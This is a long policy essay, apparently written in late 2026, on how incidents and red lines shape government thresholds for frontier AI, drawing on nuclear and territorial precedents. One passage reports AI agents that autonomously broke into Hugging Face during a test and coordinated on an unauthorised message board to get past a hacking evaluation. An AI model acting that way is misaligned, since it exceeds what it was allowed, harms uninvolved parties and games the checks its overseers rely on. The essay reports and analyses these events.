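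The participants were members of the public, and the experiments did not concern AI thresholds. Officials know more about the other country than they do, but the earlier experiments on group decisions give little reason to expect that discussing a rival's motives in committee would remove the bias.

### When doubt delays a response

Doubt about who acted can lead a government to hold back. In March 2010, an explosion sank the South Korean warship Cheonan and killed 46 sailors. Many South Koreans suspected North Korea at once, but the government waited almost two months for the findings of international investigators, who recovered parts of a torpedo and blamed a North Korean submarine. South Korea then cut most trade with the North but did not retaliate by force. Another reason for restraint was that North Korean artillery could reach Seoul.

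The United States reacted differently to the loss of the battleship Maine, which blew up in Havana harbour in February 1898, killing more than 260 people. A naval inquiry blamed a mine but could not say who had laid it. Many Americans were already hostile to Spain, which ruled Cuba and was fighting a brutal war against rebels there. By late April the two countries were at war. In 1976 a study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that the cause was probably a fire inside the ship.

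Part of the difference comes from how much harm a government expects from punishing the wrong state. If punishing the right state brings a gain of 20 and punishing the wrong one a loss of 60, the government should wait until it is more than 75 percent sure. If officials count a mistake as a loss of only 5, because they already want to act against the suspect, they need to be only a little more than 20 percent sure.

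Governments can take precautions without such certainty about past guilt. Suppose officials put the chance that a rival's programme is meant for attack at 30 percent, expect an attack to cause a loss of 40, and can prevent it with export controls that cost 5. The expected loss from doing nothing is 12, so the controls are worth having even though the programme is probably defensive. Officials might still wait if they expected to learn more before the rival finished its system. Waiting would gain them little if the rival would finish first, or if inspectors could never determine the system's purpose.

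A government is more likely to delay when it is considering punishment for a past attack, several suspects are plausible, better evidence is on its way and the wrong choice could start a war. It is more likely to set a stricter threshold when officials worry about future attacks, already distrust a particular rival and can take a precaution cheaply and soon.

By early December, Britain had punished nobody for the attack on the DWP because it had not found the culprit. But four days after the attack, Burnham was already calling for international limits on AI, which did not depend on knowing who was responsible.

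## How much does a salient incident move a threshold?

A salient incident seems to affect when a government acts and which danger it measures more than where it sets the cutoff. In Britain, parts of Burnham's call for limits on AI predated the attack on the DWP by months. In the United States, the arrival of a model that had not harmed anyone did the most to change policy.

### How an incident can change a decision

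People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit Tversky and Kahneman described in *Availability* (1973). In one experiment, people listened to lists of 39 names, such as 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. They later recalled about 12 of the famous names but 8 of the others. Of the 99 people who had to say whether a list held more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

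A minister who has just dealt with a hacked department can easily picture another attack. An epidemic that someone started with AI's help is harder to picture because there is no known case. The minister may therefore overrate the danger of hacking relative to that of an AI-assisted epidemic, though applying the experiment to ministers is an inference.

An incident is evidence of risk, so a strong reaction to it is not always a bias. Suppose an official thinks serious AI attacks happen once in ten years, with about the confidence of someone who has seen one in ten years of watching. If an attack comes in the following year, the official has in effect seen two in eleven years, so the estimated yearly risk should rise from 10 to 18 percent. After five more years without an attack, it should fall to 12.5 percent, or two in sixteen. An official who relies on vivid memories might instead jump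 to 50 percent and be back at 10 a few years later, a larger change than the evidence supports but a less lasting one.

Alarm can also spread from person to person. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe how some people take a danger seriously because others do, assuming that the others know something, while some hide their doubts so as not to look callous. Each new voice makes the danger more prominent, which persuades or silences more people, and anyone who gains from the alarm can help it along. They argue, for example, that the alarm in 1978 at Love Canal, a New York State neighbourhood beside an old chemical dump, far exceeded the evidence of harm. Congress created a national clean-up programme two years later.

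Small differences can decide whether alarm spreads. Suppose that after an incident, one of ten ministers will call for a strict rule whatever the others do. The second will join if one colleague has, the third if two have, and so on, so all ten end up in favour. If the second minister waits for two colleagues instead of one, nobody follows the first, and the rule has one supporter instead of ten even though the ministers' opinions are almost the same.

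An alarming incident rarely changes policy by itself. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that policy changes only when officials notice a problem, somebody has a solution ready, and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. An incident can open this "policy window", but it soon closes. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, senators had a plan for wider background checks on gun buyers, but too few of them voted for it when it reached the Senate floor four months later.

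Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) calls such incidents focusing events, which it defines as sudden and fairly rare events that cause harm or suggest that greater harm is possible, affect a particular place or group, and become known to officials and the public at about the same time. Birkland found that their effect depends partly on who is ready to use them. A network of scientists and engineers pressed for better policy after each earthquake, but the equivalent network for hurricanes was much weaker.

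### How long attention lasts

In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), Justin Gallagher used American flood insurance records to measure how long a disaster influences people. In the year after a flood, flooded communities held about 9 percent more policies than they otherwise would have. The increase then shrank and disappeared after about nine years. In communities that stayed dry but watched the same local television, the increase was about a third as large. Gallagher concluded that people learned from floods but either forgot the older ones or had never heard of them.

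House prices show a similar pattern. Homes on the floodplain in Albany, Georgia, lost value after a major flood in 1994. Atreya, Ferreira and Kriesel found in *Forgetting the Flood?* (2013) that this discount disappeared four to nine years after the flood.

Ministers face a new crisis every week, so their attention probably fades much faster than a homeowner's. Suppose concern about an AI incident halves every six months, and a new rule can pass only while at least a third of the original concern remains. The rule must then pass within about nine and a half months. Four-fifths of the concern remains when a president signs an order after eight weeks, but only an eighth is left by the time a legislature acts after 18 months. If attention to AI fades this way, incidents should produce executive orders and amendments to existing bills more often than new laws. A series of incidents could give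 governments longer to act.

### From Mythos to the June order

Until April 2026, the Trump administration opposed federal rules for frontier models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, by a columnist engaged to an Anthropic employee, collects some remarks by administration officials. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, complained of a "doomer industrial complex". In June 2025, the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its AI testing institute, renaming it CAISI.

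| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | Sacks leaves his post |
| About a week before Mythos | Vance and Bessent question technology executives about the security of AI models |
| Week of 6 April | Anthropic announces Mythos and gives about 40 companies access |
| April | Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, summon the heads of large banks |
| 6 May | Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, says an order is under study |
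| 21 May | Trump cancels the signing |
| 2 June | Trump signs a revised order |

Mythos fits most of Birkland's definition. It did no known damage, but Anthropic said it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, which suggested that greater harm was possible. It departs from the definition in that officials seem to have known about it before the public did. Varghese (2026) reports in *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* that Anthropic had been discussing the model's abilities with the government.

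The order mentions only "new national security considerations". The clearest official explanation came from Hassett, who told Fox Business that the White House was considering a process for AI models that could create vulnerabilities, and added that "Mythos is the first" (Goldman, 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). Bessent called the model "very powerful" when he explained the meeting with the banks, and anonymous officials told E&E News that he was unhappy with how slowly the administration was responding to it. PYMNTS, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Mythos and other powerful systems had triggered the discussions.

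A company can profit from a reputation for building models too powerful to release, so the alarm could have been a cascade of the kind Kuran and Sunstein describe. Sacks raised this possibility when he asked on his podcast whether Anthropic was just scaring people again, but he concluded that the hacking threat was "more on the real side" (Fortune 2026). He is a frequent critic of the company and had no obvious reason to help it, so his view is good evidence that officials were responding to a real change in ability as well as to the publicity.

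A change of staff could also explain part of the shift. According to Tech Brew, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Bessent took over Sacks's role, and people saw them as more concerned with security than he had been. This happened within weeks of the Mythos announcement, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Sacks's departure could have made officials more willing to act on Mythos without being enough on its own to make them act.

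Officials had also been testing models before Mythos. By early May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that most large developers already had testing agreements with CAISI. It accepts that Mythos led to the order, but argues that the model changed the administration's overall approach very little. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, calls the same order a fundamental shift.

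The two judgements have different starting points. Cameron compares the order with the administration's earlier hands-off policy, while CSIS compares it with the licensing system that Hassett seemed to have in mind when he spoke of approving models like drugs. The order did give the government a new official threshold based on hacking ability, but developers were still free to refuse.

The cancelled signing is the episode that best separates the incident from the details of the rule. The draft from May gave the government 90 days of early access. In *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, Görgen (2026) describes the draft as a compromise between officials who saw Mythos as a national emergency and a faction around Sacks that wanted to protect American companies from regulation. Citing the Washington Post, Görgen reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks each spoke to Trump in the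 hours before the signing. Trump then said that he did not want to "get in the way" of the American lead, according to *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026).

Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a version with a 30-day period, two-thirds shorter than before. Mythos was just as capable as it had been on 21 May, so the threat it posed can't explain the cut. Lobbying and Trump's fear of losing the lead are better explanations. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the White House also insisted it was not overseeing all new models.

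Mythos led to much less in Britain that spring. On 15 April, two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats*, that new models could do hacking work that had once required rare expertise. The government had evidence, because the AI Security Institute had tested Mythos (WiredGov, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026). The governing Labour Party had also promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* urged it to keep that promise. Yet Mythos led only to a letter in Britain, although it led to a threshold in a country whose leaders had opposed one.

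### What the letter prompted in Britain, and what the attack prompted

Seven months later, Burnham announced a much larger response. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. They thought it highly uncertain whether AI could one day build better AI without human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. They wrote that AI might, on the current course, advance faster than people's ability to control it.

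The letter included new measurements of the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete alone. The institute had once found that this length was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then had improved even faster (Woollacott (2026), *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). Tasks get 2.8 times longer in a year if their length doubles every eight months, and 5.3 times longer if it doubles every five. The directors also reported that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares (Faisal (2026), *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

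The next day, Burnham read part of the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. He said that humans must remain in control of AI and proposed four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the companies. And AI should serve the public good and be kept from people who would misuse it. Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027, when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies.

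| Announcement | Likely prompt | Already under way |
|---|---|---|
| Four guardrails | The letter and talks with AI companies | A Commons committee had published similar principles two weeks earlier |
| Manchester Compact | Britain's G20 presidency, with new urgency from the letter | Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda |
| Cabinet committee on AI | Probably the letter | No earlier plan is publicly known |
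| Investigation at the DWP and a review of every department's cyber defences | The attack | No earlier plan is publicly known |
| Review of whether new cybersecurity rules should cover government services | Probably the attack | The bill containing the rules |

Burnham's account supports this division. He told the hearing that the intervention had come from conversations with AI companies, the institute and other leaders (transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He mentioned the attack on the DWP as a sign that "something is changing" when he described the rise in AI-assisted hacking. The Prime Minister's Office likewise presented the reviews of cyber defences separately, as work to keep people safe at home.

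The division isn't perfect. Burnham called the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, two days after the attack, and the institute's letter came a day later. The attack could have prompted the calls, or made Burnham more receptive to what he heard. Given the timing, the institute may also have written its letter partly to support an announcement he already planned to make. If so, the letter would be good evidence for his policy but wouldn't have caused it.

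Fear of recursive self-improvement also predated that weekend. On 24 September, campaigners had urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). Several heads of state had issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" by the 28th, when Brakel (2026) responded with *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*. In early October, Breese described the British government as still struggling to agree on which risks its rules should address. The letter seems to have helped settle that question.

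### Did governments measure the danger they had just seen?

The American threshold closely matches the danger that Mythos made vivid. Officials saw a model that could hack and wrote a threshold based on hacking. They had set no threshold for biology a year earlier, when OpenAI's o3 matched top virologists, nor had they summoned industry leaders to the Treasury over o3, as they did over Mythos.

Salience is not the only explanation for this difference, because early access is more useful for defending against hacking than against biological threats. A bank that gets a hacking model a month early can use it to repair its own software, but a hospital with early access to a model that could help make a virus would have no such quick fix. A government that carefully calculated risks might therefore also have started with hacking.

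The Biden administration's 2023 executive order is a counterexample, because it set a special threshold for biological models although no one was known to have made a weapon with AI. Counting the COVID-19 pandemic as the salient incident, because it had perhaps made epidemics easy to imagine, would stretch the idea so far that it could explain almost any rule. It is safer to conclude that governments can set thresholds for dangers they have not seen, and that a recent incident makes them more likely to address one danger before others.

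In Britain, the most vivid event was a hack. Burnham spoke mainly about losing control of AI, but the practical measures mostly dealt with hacking. Ministers ordered reviews of specific systems and promised to amend a specific bill, and the Budget had already put another £500 million into model testing and cyber defence. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of attacks. The guardrails against losing control did not yet have a measure, cutoff or consequence, though the AI Security Institute was due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting.

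### Incidents that changed little

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed real break-ins in which the suspected attacker, a rival of the United States, had used Claude. But when Mythos arrived five months later, the United States still had no federal threshold for frontier models.

The intrusions of July 2026 were more dramatic. On 11 July, an AI system attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Ten days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack during a test of their hacking ability. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved company's systems entirely on their own.

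People at first thought that one or two agents were responsible, but the research institute METR found that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, trying to work out how to get past a common hacking test (Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026)).

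Neither Britain nor the United States passed a rule on loss of control after this incident, although it looks like the perfect focusing event for one. The White House finished its testing scheme in August, on the schedule it had set in June. In a September letter on the UK Parliament website, the chair of the Commons science committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

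The intrusions may have had smaller effects. The voluntary pact that six companies signed with Trump in September covers AI that gets into systems without permission, and the White House task force began asking for incident reports in October. The liability rule in the draft SAFE AI Act would also fit the July case well. The timing makes a connection plausible, but these measures also address concerns people had raised for years.

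Kingdon's and Birkland's ideas may explain why the response was weak. Few members of the public noticed any harm, and METR's findings came out more than six weeks after the attack began, when some of the attention had probably faded. The White House had just chosen a voluntary approach and had little reason to reopen the argument. Hugging Face, the victim, did not demand restrictions. Its head, Clément Delangue, said his staff saw no malicious intent at OpenAI and argued that defenders needed more powerful models without restrictions, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*. Mythos, by contrast, alarmed the banks and led the treasury secretary to press for action.

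Of the four events (the break-ins with Claude, the arrival of Mythos, the July intrusions and the attack on the DWP), only the arrival of Mythos had led to a new national threshold by early December, and it was the only one that had harmed nobody. Four events are too few for a general rule, all four were famous, and the attack on the DWP had happened little more than a week earlier. But they are evidence against the idea that governments simply respond in proportion to the damage.

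### How to tell whether an incident moved the line

Judging whether an incident moved a threshold requires some idea of what the government would have done without it. The best evidence would be a draft from before the incident. If officials had already written the rule and then signed it unchanged, the incident only brought the date forward. If they changed the measure, the cutoff, who decides or the consequence, and nothing else happened in between, the incident probably moved the threshold.

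No American draft from before Mythos is public. The administration's earlier opposition makes it unlikely that officials were about to adopt a hacking threshold anyway, so Mythos probably changed what the government measured. It would be harder to show that Mythos affected the cutoff, because the cutoff is secret.

Researchers would also have to separate the effect of an incident's drama from the effect of the information it provides. They could compare a test result that came with a public scare to an equally alarming one that did not. The biology and hacking results are roughly such a pair, but the two dangers differ in too many other ways. A better comparison would involve a single danger, for example between two governments that received the same secret test results when only one had recently suffered an attack.

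In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Eisensee and Strömberg measured how media attention affects American aid after natural disasters, using the fact that other news can push a disaster out of the headlines. A disaster during the Olympic Games needed about three times as many casualties as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of receiving aid. The Games don't change how deadly a disaster is, so the difference must come from attention. Once there are enough AI incidents, researchers could check whether governments respond less to those that companies disclose on busy news days.

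In Britain, the most useful documents would be the government's G20 plans from before 26 November. If those plans already included the four guardrails and the cabinet committee, the attack and the letter at most changed the date of the announcement. If they included only a general promise to discuss AI, officials' notes from that weekend might show whether the guardrails came from the institute's evidence or from the shock of the attack.

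## Which red lines between states hold?

The limits on AI that Burnham hopes to agree in 2027 would be between governments, and no court could enforce them. Such limits seem to hold best when they are drawn at an obvious point and a rival has little to gain by crossing them. Researchers have studied red lines mainly in disputes over territory and nuclear weapons, so applying their findings to AI is an inference.

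### Four ways around a red line

In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), Dan Altman describes crises in which one state looks for gains it can take without crossing its rival's red lines, and the rival tries to draw lines that leave nothing to take. Altman calls such a gain a fait accompli. The state takes something limited without permission and bets that the victim will let it go rather than start a war. Many political scientists instead explain crises as contests of nerve, in which each side tries to convince the other that it is willing to fight.

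He names four weaknesses that make a red line easier to get around. A line is *arbitrary* if nothing distinguishes it from the points on either side, *imprecise* if people can disagree about where it lies, *incomplete* if a rival can get what it wants without crossing it, and *unverifiable* if nobody can tell whether the rival has crossed it.

Suppose a state warns its neighbour not to station more than 5,000 soldiers near their border. The neighbour could send 5,100, since few governments would go to war over an extra hundred. It could also put them 40 kilometres away and argue that this isn't "near", send missiles instead of soldiers, or move the soldiers at night in civilian lorries.

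A government that fixes one weakness in a red line can easily make another worse. A limit of 5,000 soldiers is precise, but it is no more natural than a limit of 6,000. "No soldiers at all" would be a more obvious line, but the neighbour would have to give up more to respect it, and might refuse.

Not everyone thinks the position of a red line matters most. In a student thesis on red lines over Taiwan, *Assessing Red Lines in the US-China-Taiwan Trilateral Relationship* (2022), Hannah Kohatsu concluded that a strong line also needs a threat and a justification. An arbitrary line is the hardest to justify, so her view overlaps with the view that position matters most.

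### Seizures of territory since 1918

Altman tested his theory on land grabs, in which one state seizes a small part of another's territory. He collected every case since 1918 and found that two-thirds targeted gray areas, by which he meant islands awkwardly located between two states' main territories and stretches of ambiguous border.

States gain land far more often by seizing it than by threatening other states. PoliSciData's *States Win Territory by Fait Accompli, Not Coercive Threats*, a summary of Altman's later work, reports 112 land grabs between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which a public threat made another state hand over territory. In a 2018 talk, *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, Altman counted 36 seizures of islands since 1918. Only one, Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982, led to war, and no third country fired a shot to defend the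 victim in any of them.

The two-thirds figure lacks a comparison, which weakens it as evidence. If two-thirds of all the places that states wanted to seize were gray areas, the ambiguity would have made no difference. Many disputed islands are also small and nearly empty, so their owners may have decided they were not worth a war, regardless of how clear their title was. A better test would compare places of similar value with and without clear boundaries.

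Land grabs are also a risky way to expand. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), Altman studied 175 attempts at conquest up to 2024 for his new book and found that miscalculated seizures started many of the wars since 1945. He also found only a handful of cases in a century in which a state took a neighbour's land slice by slice in peacetime, including Germany in the 1930s. This should reassure governments somewhat about rivals who might plan to wear down a line in small steps. It is less reassuring for AI, because developers improve their models in small steps whether or not anyone plans to evade a line.

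### Enrichment, weaponization and testing

Altman and Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, applied the four weaknesses to nuclear proliferation. A government that wants to stop another from getting the bomb can draw its line early, when the other state starts to enrich uranium, or later, when it builds or tests a weapon:

| Line | What a state can do without crossing it | Main weakness | Cost to the government that draws it |
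|---|---|---|---|
| No enrichment | Train scientists, build power reactors, perhaps make plutonium | Incomplete unless it also covers plutonium; small plants are easy to hide | Disputes with states that may only want fuel |
| No weaponization | Stockpile material for many bombs | Hard to define and to see | Little time left to act |
| No test | Build an arsenal it has not tested | Incomplete | It may face a state that already has the bomb |

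A ban on nuclear tests is the easiest red line to monitor, because instruments around the world can detect all but the smallest nuclear explosions. But a country can build nuclear weapons without testing them, as South Africa did. In 1977, the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert and pressed it to stop. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) notes that South Africa held no test but went on to build a handful of weapons in secret.

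Governments have exploited imprecise wording too. India called its 1974 nuclear explosion "peaceful". Israel promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In 1968 its ambassador in Washington, Yitzhak Rabin, told American officials that an untested, unannounced weapon would not count as introduced.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar problem with weaponization. It forbids most of its members to manufacture nuclear weapons, but as Dalton, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) explain in *Toward a Nuclear Firewall*, it defines neither a nuclear weapon nor the evidence that would show a state was seeking one. Its inspectors check nuclear material because it is the part of a bomb programme they can count best. They treat 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as enough for a first bomb. They have no general mandate to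 check other parts of a programme, such as warhead design and missiles.

Levite and Dalton define a nuclear threshold state as one that could make at least one device within about three to six months of deciding to. They argue that any estimate of that time is subjective. Scientists inside a programme may promise too much, as Iraq's did to Saddam Hussein, while foreign experts may assume the programme will follow the same careful steps their own country took decades ago.

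An early line avoids some of these difficulties but is harder to enforce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's bomb would do a government 100 units of harm and an air strike to prevent it would do 30. If one in ten states that enrich uranium would go on to build a bomb, the expected harm from enrichment is 10, less than the harm from a strike, so a threat to bomb an enrichment plant is not believable. If six in ten states that design warheads would go on to build them, the expected harm is 60, and a threat to strike at that stage is believable. But spies might discover nine in ten large enrichment plants and only a quarter of design projects, so the government would miss most violations of the line it would be willing to enforce.

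It could attach a penalty to the early line that would hurt it less, such as sanctions with a loss to itself of 5. The United States did something similar in 1979, when it cut off aid to Pakistan over its enrichment programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Washington needed Pakistan's help and restored the aid. Pakistan went on to build nuclear weapons. A government that draws a line years ahead of the danger has to keep enforcing it even when it wants other things from the same country.

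### Does an unpunished violation destroy credibility?

Many officials and commentators think no one will believe a government again after it lets a rival cross its red line. Its leader may also lose support at home. In 1994 Fearon argued that voters punish a leader who makes a public threat and backs down, a penalty he called audience costs. The prospect of that penalty makes the threat harder to abandon, so rivals have reason to take it seriously. In a 2007 survey experiment, Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who stayed out of the crisis.

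In September 1962, President Kennedy warned that the "gravest issues" would arise if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. When spy planes photographed missiles there in October, he told his advisers that he should have said a month earlier that the United States did not care. Because he had said that it did, he thought that doing nothing would increase the risks.

Altman later used declassified documents to study eleven red lines from that crisis. He found that crossing a red line need not destroy the credibility of the threat behind it at once, and may briefly increase it. Just after crossing a line, the violator does not know whether retaliation is coming. During this "window of credibility", the other side can offer restraint in return for a concession. Suppose the violator sees a 40 percent chance of retaliation that would do it 50 units of harm. It should be willing to make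 a concession worth up to 20 units to avoid that. Three months later it may see only a 5 percent chance, and will then concede no more than 2.5 units.

On 27 October, for example, a missile battery in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Kennedy's advisers had agreed days earlier to bomb any battery that did this, but Kennedy held back. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that American forces would fire back next time, and that he needed an answer on the nuclear missiles by the next day. On the 28th, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw them.

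Khrushchev's son Sergei later wrote that the loss of the plane convinced his father that he was losing control of events. But Khrushchev gave it less weight in his memoirs, and he had other reasons to give way, including the American naval blockade and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy had also warned against Soviet combat forces in Cuba, but about 41,000 Soviet troops went there without punishment. Most eventually left, mainly because Khrushchev and Fidel Castro fell out.

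Syria in 2013 fits Altman's account more closely. President Obama had warned that the use of chemical weapons would change his calculations about intervening. After a nerve gas attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, he prepared air strikes but did not carry them out. Within weeks, Syria agreed to give up its declared chemical arsenal. It would hardly have agreed if it had stopped fearing an attack. But it kept or rebuilt part of the arsenal and used nerve gas again in 2017, so the fear did not last.

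Research on longer periods is divided. Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders judge a threat by the power and interests behind it, and pay little attention to whether the same country backed down before. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found in 2015 that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. Altman's finding does not settle the question, because it concerns what happens within one crisis, in which both sides had unusually strong reasons to fear escalation, and a violator who is frightened during a crisis can still be bolder a year later.

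Altman also found that governments often combined a clear demand with a vague consequence, as Kennedy did in September 1962. A clear demand lets the rival know what to avoid. A precise consequence can weaken the threat, because the rival may not believe a threat of war over a small violation and may decide that the violation is worth mild sanctions. Governments that threatened economic sanctions between 1971 and 2000 were also more often specific about the demand (74 percent of the time) than about the consequence (47 percent), and threats with specific demands succeeded more often.

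However, a clear demand does not guarantee that a red line will hold. In June 2006, as North Korea prepared to launch a long-range missile, President George W. Bush called a launch unacceptable. North Korea launched the missile days later and tested a nuclear device that October. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) concluded that red lines against North Korea were easy to set but difficult to enforce.

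### How the lines on Iran moved

Over twenty years, governments drew at least six lines on Iran's nuclear programme. They measured different things, and the limits moved both up and down:

| Date | Who drew it | Line |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | United States and allies | No enrichment |
| 2012 | Obama | No nuclear weapon |
| September 2012 | Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu | Less uranium enriched to 20 percent than one bomb would need |
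| 2015 | Iran and six powers, by agreement | Enrichment up to 3.67 percent, with a stockpile of at most 300 kilograms |
| May 2025 | Trump administration | No enrichment |
| April 2026 | Trump administration | A moratorium, according to a critic in the House of Lords |

Obama's officials worded their statements carefully, which the Carnegie Endowment (2012) saw as an attempt to deter Iran and reassure allies without escalating unnecessarily. Obama's line was hard to verify because nobody outside Iran could be sure of seeing the final assembly of a bomb. Netanyahu's was easier to verify because inspectors could weigh the uranium, but it covered only one kind of uranium. Iran turned part of its stock into a form less suitable for a weapon and stayed below Netanyahu's line while continuing to install centrifuges.

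Writers at the time disagreed about whether such lines helped. Singh (2012), in *Defining Our Red Lines*, argued that they made diplomacy easier and war less likely. The American Interest's *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* objected that governments lose credibility when they keep moving their lines. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, thought the early policy had focused too much on finding a single line and too little on what Iran wanted.

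The 2015 agreement held for about four years. Trump withdrew from it in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year and started enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, in 2021. Officials often judged the danger by "breakout time", the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University called such timelines arbitrary and thought Iran was more likely to build a bomb at a secret site, where a count of known centrifuges would give no warning.

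In February 2024 the former head of Iran's atomic agency, Ali Akbar Salehi, said Iran had passed every scientific threshold. He compared the bomb to a car for which Iran had already made the engine and the gearbox. That August, Noronha (2024) was still urging American officials in *Blocking the Breakout* to decide where their red line was and how they would enforce it. Noronha worked for JINSA, a group that favours a hard line on Iran, but the timing matters because Iran had by then been enriching uranium to 60 percent for more than three years.

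### Did the line or the wider conflict decide when war came?

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders on 13 June 2025. It called the attack pre-emptive and said Iran was "closer than ever" to a nuclear weapon, according to a parliamentary briefing reprinted in Tax Research UK's *The House of Commons Library on the Iran/Israel conflict* (2025). Nine days later the United States bombed three sites, at Isfahan, Natanz and Fordow. Britain's foreign secretary told the Commons that the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had described the action as "intentionally limited" (Hansard, 2025).

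Some events just before the attack fit the idea that Iran had crossed a line. In May, inspectors estimated that Iran had about 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about nine bombs if enriched further. On 12 June, the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Trump's deadline of about two months for talks with Iran had also just passed.

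But Iran had held enough of this uranium for one bomb since mid-2022, so it had been past Netanyahu's line for about three years. American intelligence still judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon, although Israel alleged that it had resumed secret work on one. The biggest change was that Iran had become less able to hit back. In 2024 Israel crippled Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally in the region, and damaged Iran's air defences, and that December Syria's government, which was friendly to Iran, fell. As an illustration, if the benefit of an attack to Israel was 40 and the expected harm to Israel fell from 60 to 30, Israel would have attacked even if the nuclear programme had not advanced.

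Iran's nuclear programme therefore explains why its nuclear sites were the target, and the wider conflict probably explains much of the timing. This is uncertain, because Iran's stockpile grew almost tenfold between 2022 and 2025 and may have crossed a private Israeli red line as it did.

The wider conflict explains the war of 2026 even better. The Home Office's *Impact of the conflict inside Iran on Iranian civilians* (2026) says that the United States and Israel began a new campaign on 28 February, citing a lack of progress in nuclear talks and threats from Iran. The House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026) gives their aims as regime change and an attack on the nuclear and missile programmes, but enforcing a limit on enrichment would not require regime change. The strikes of June 2025 had also badly damaged Iran's main enrichment plants, so a government that looked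 only at known capability would have been less worried than before.

Iran had also weakened at home. In January its security forces had violently put down large protests, and the United States had then begun its biggest military build-up in the region since 2003. According to *US and Israeli Strikes on Iran* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, Trump and Netanyahu seemed to think Iran was weak enough for air power alone to succeed.

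Poor verification may still have contributed. After the 2025 strikes, Iran kept inspectors away from the bombed sites, so nobody outside the country, including officials who feared the worst, could confirm what had happened to the enriched uranium.

A ceasefire began on 8 April 2026. That month a member of the House of Lords complained that the Americans had first said Iran should never have a nuclear programme and were now asking for a moratorium (Hansard, 2026). Fighting resumed in July, and about six months after the February strikes the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026) reported that there were no talks on ending the conflict. Levite and Dalton warn that Iran and others could decide that being close to a bomb does not protect them and that they need the bomb itself, while other states could decide that even getting close is too dangerous.

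### The same weaknesses in AI

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, calls for red lines that are clear and enforceable, but AI makes it difficult to draw clear lines and to enforce them.
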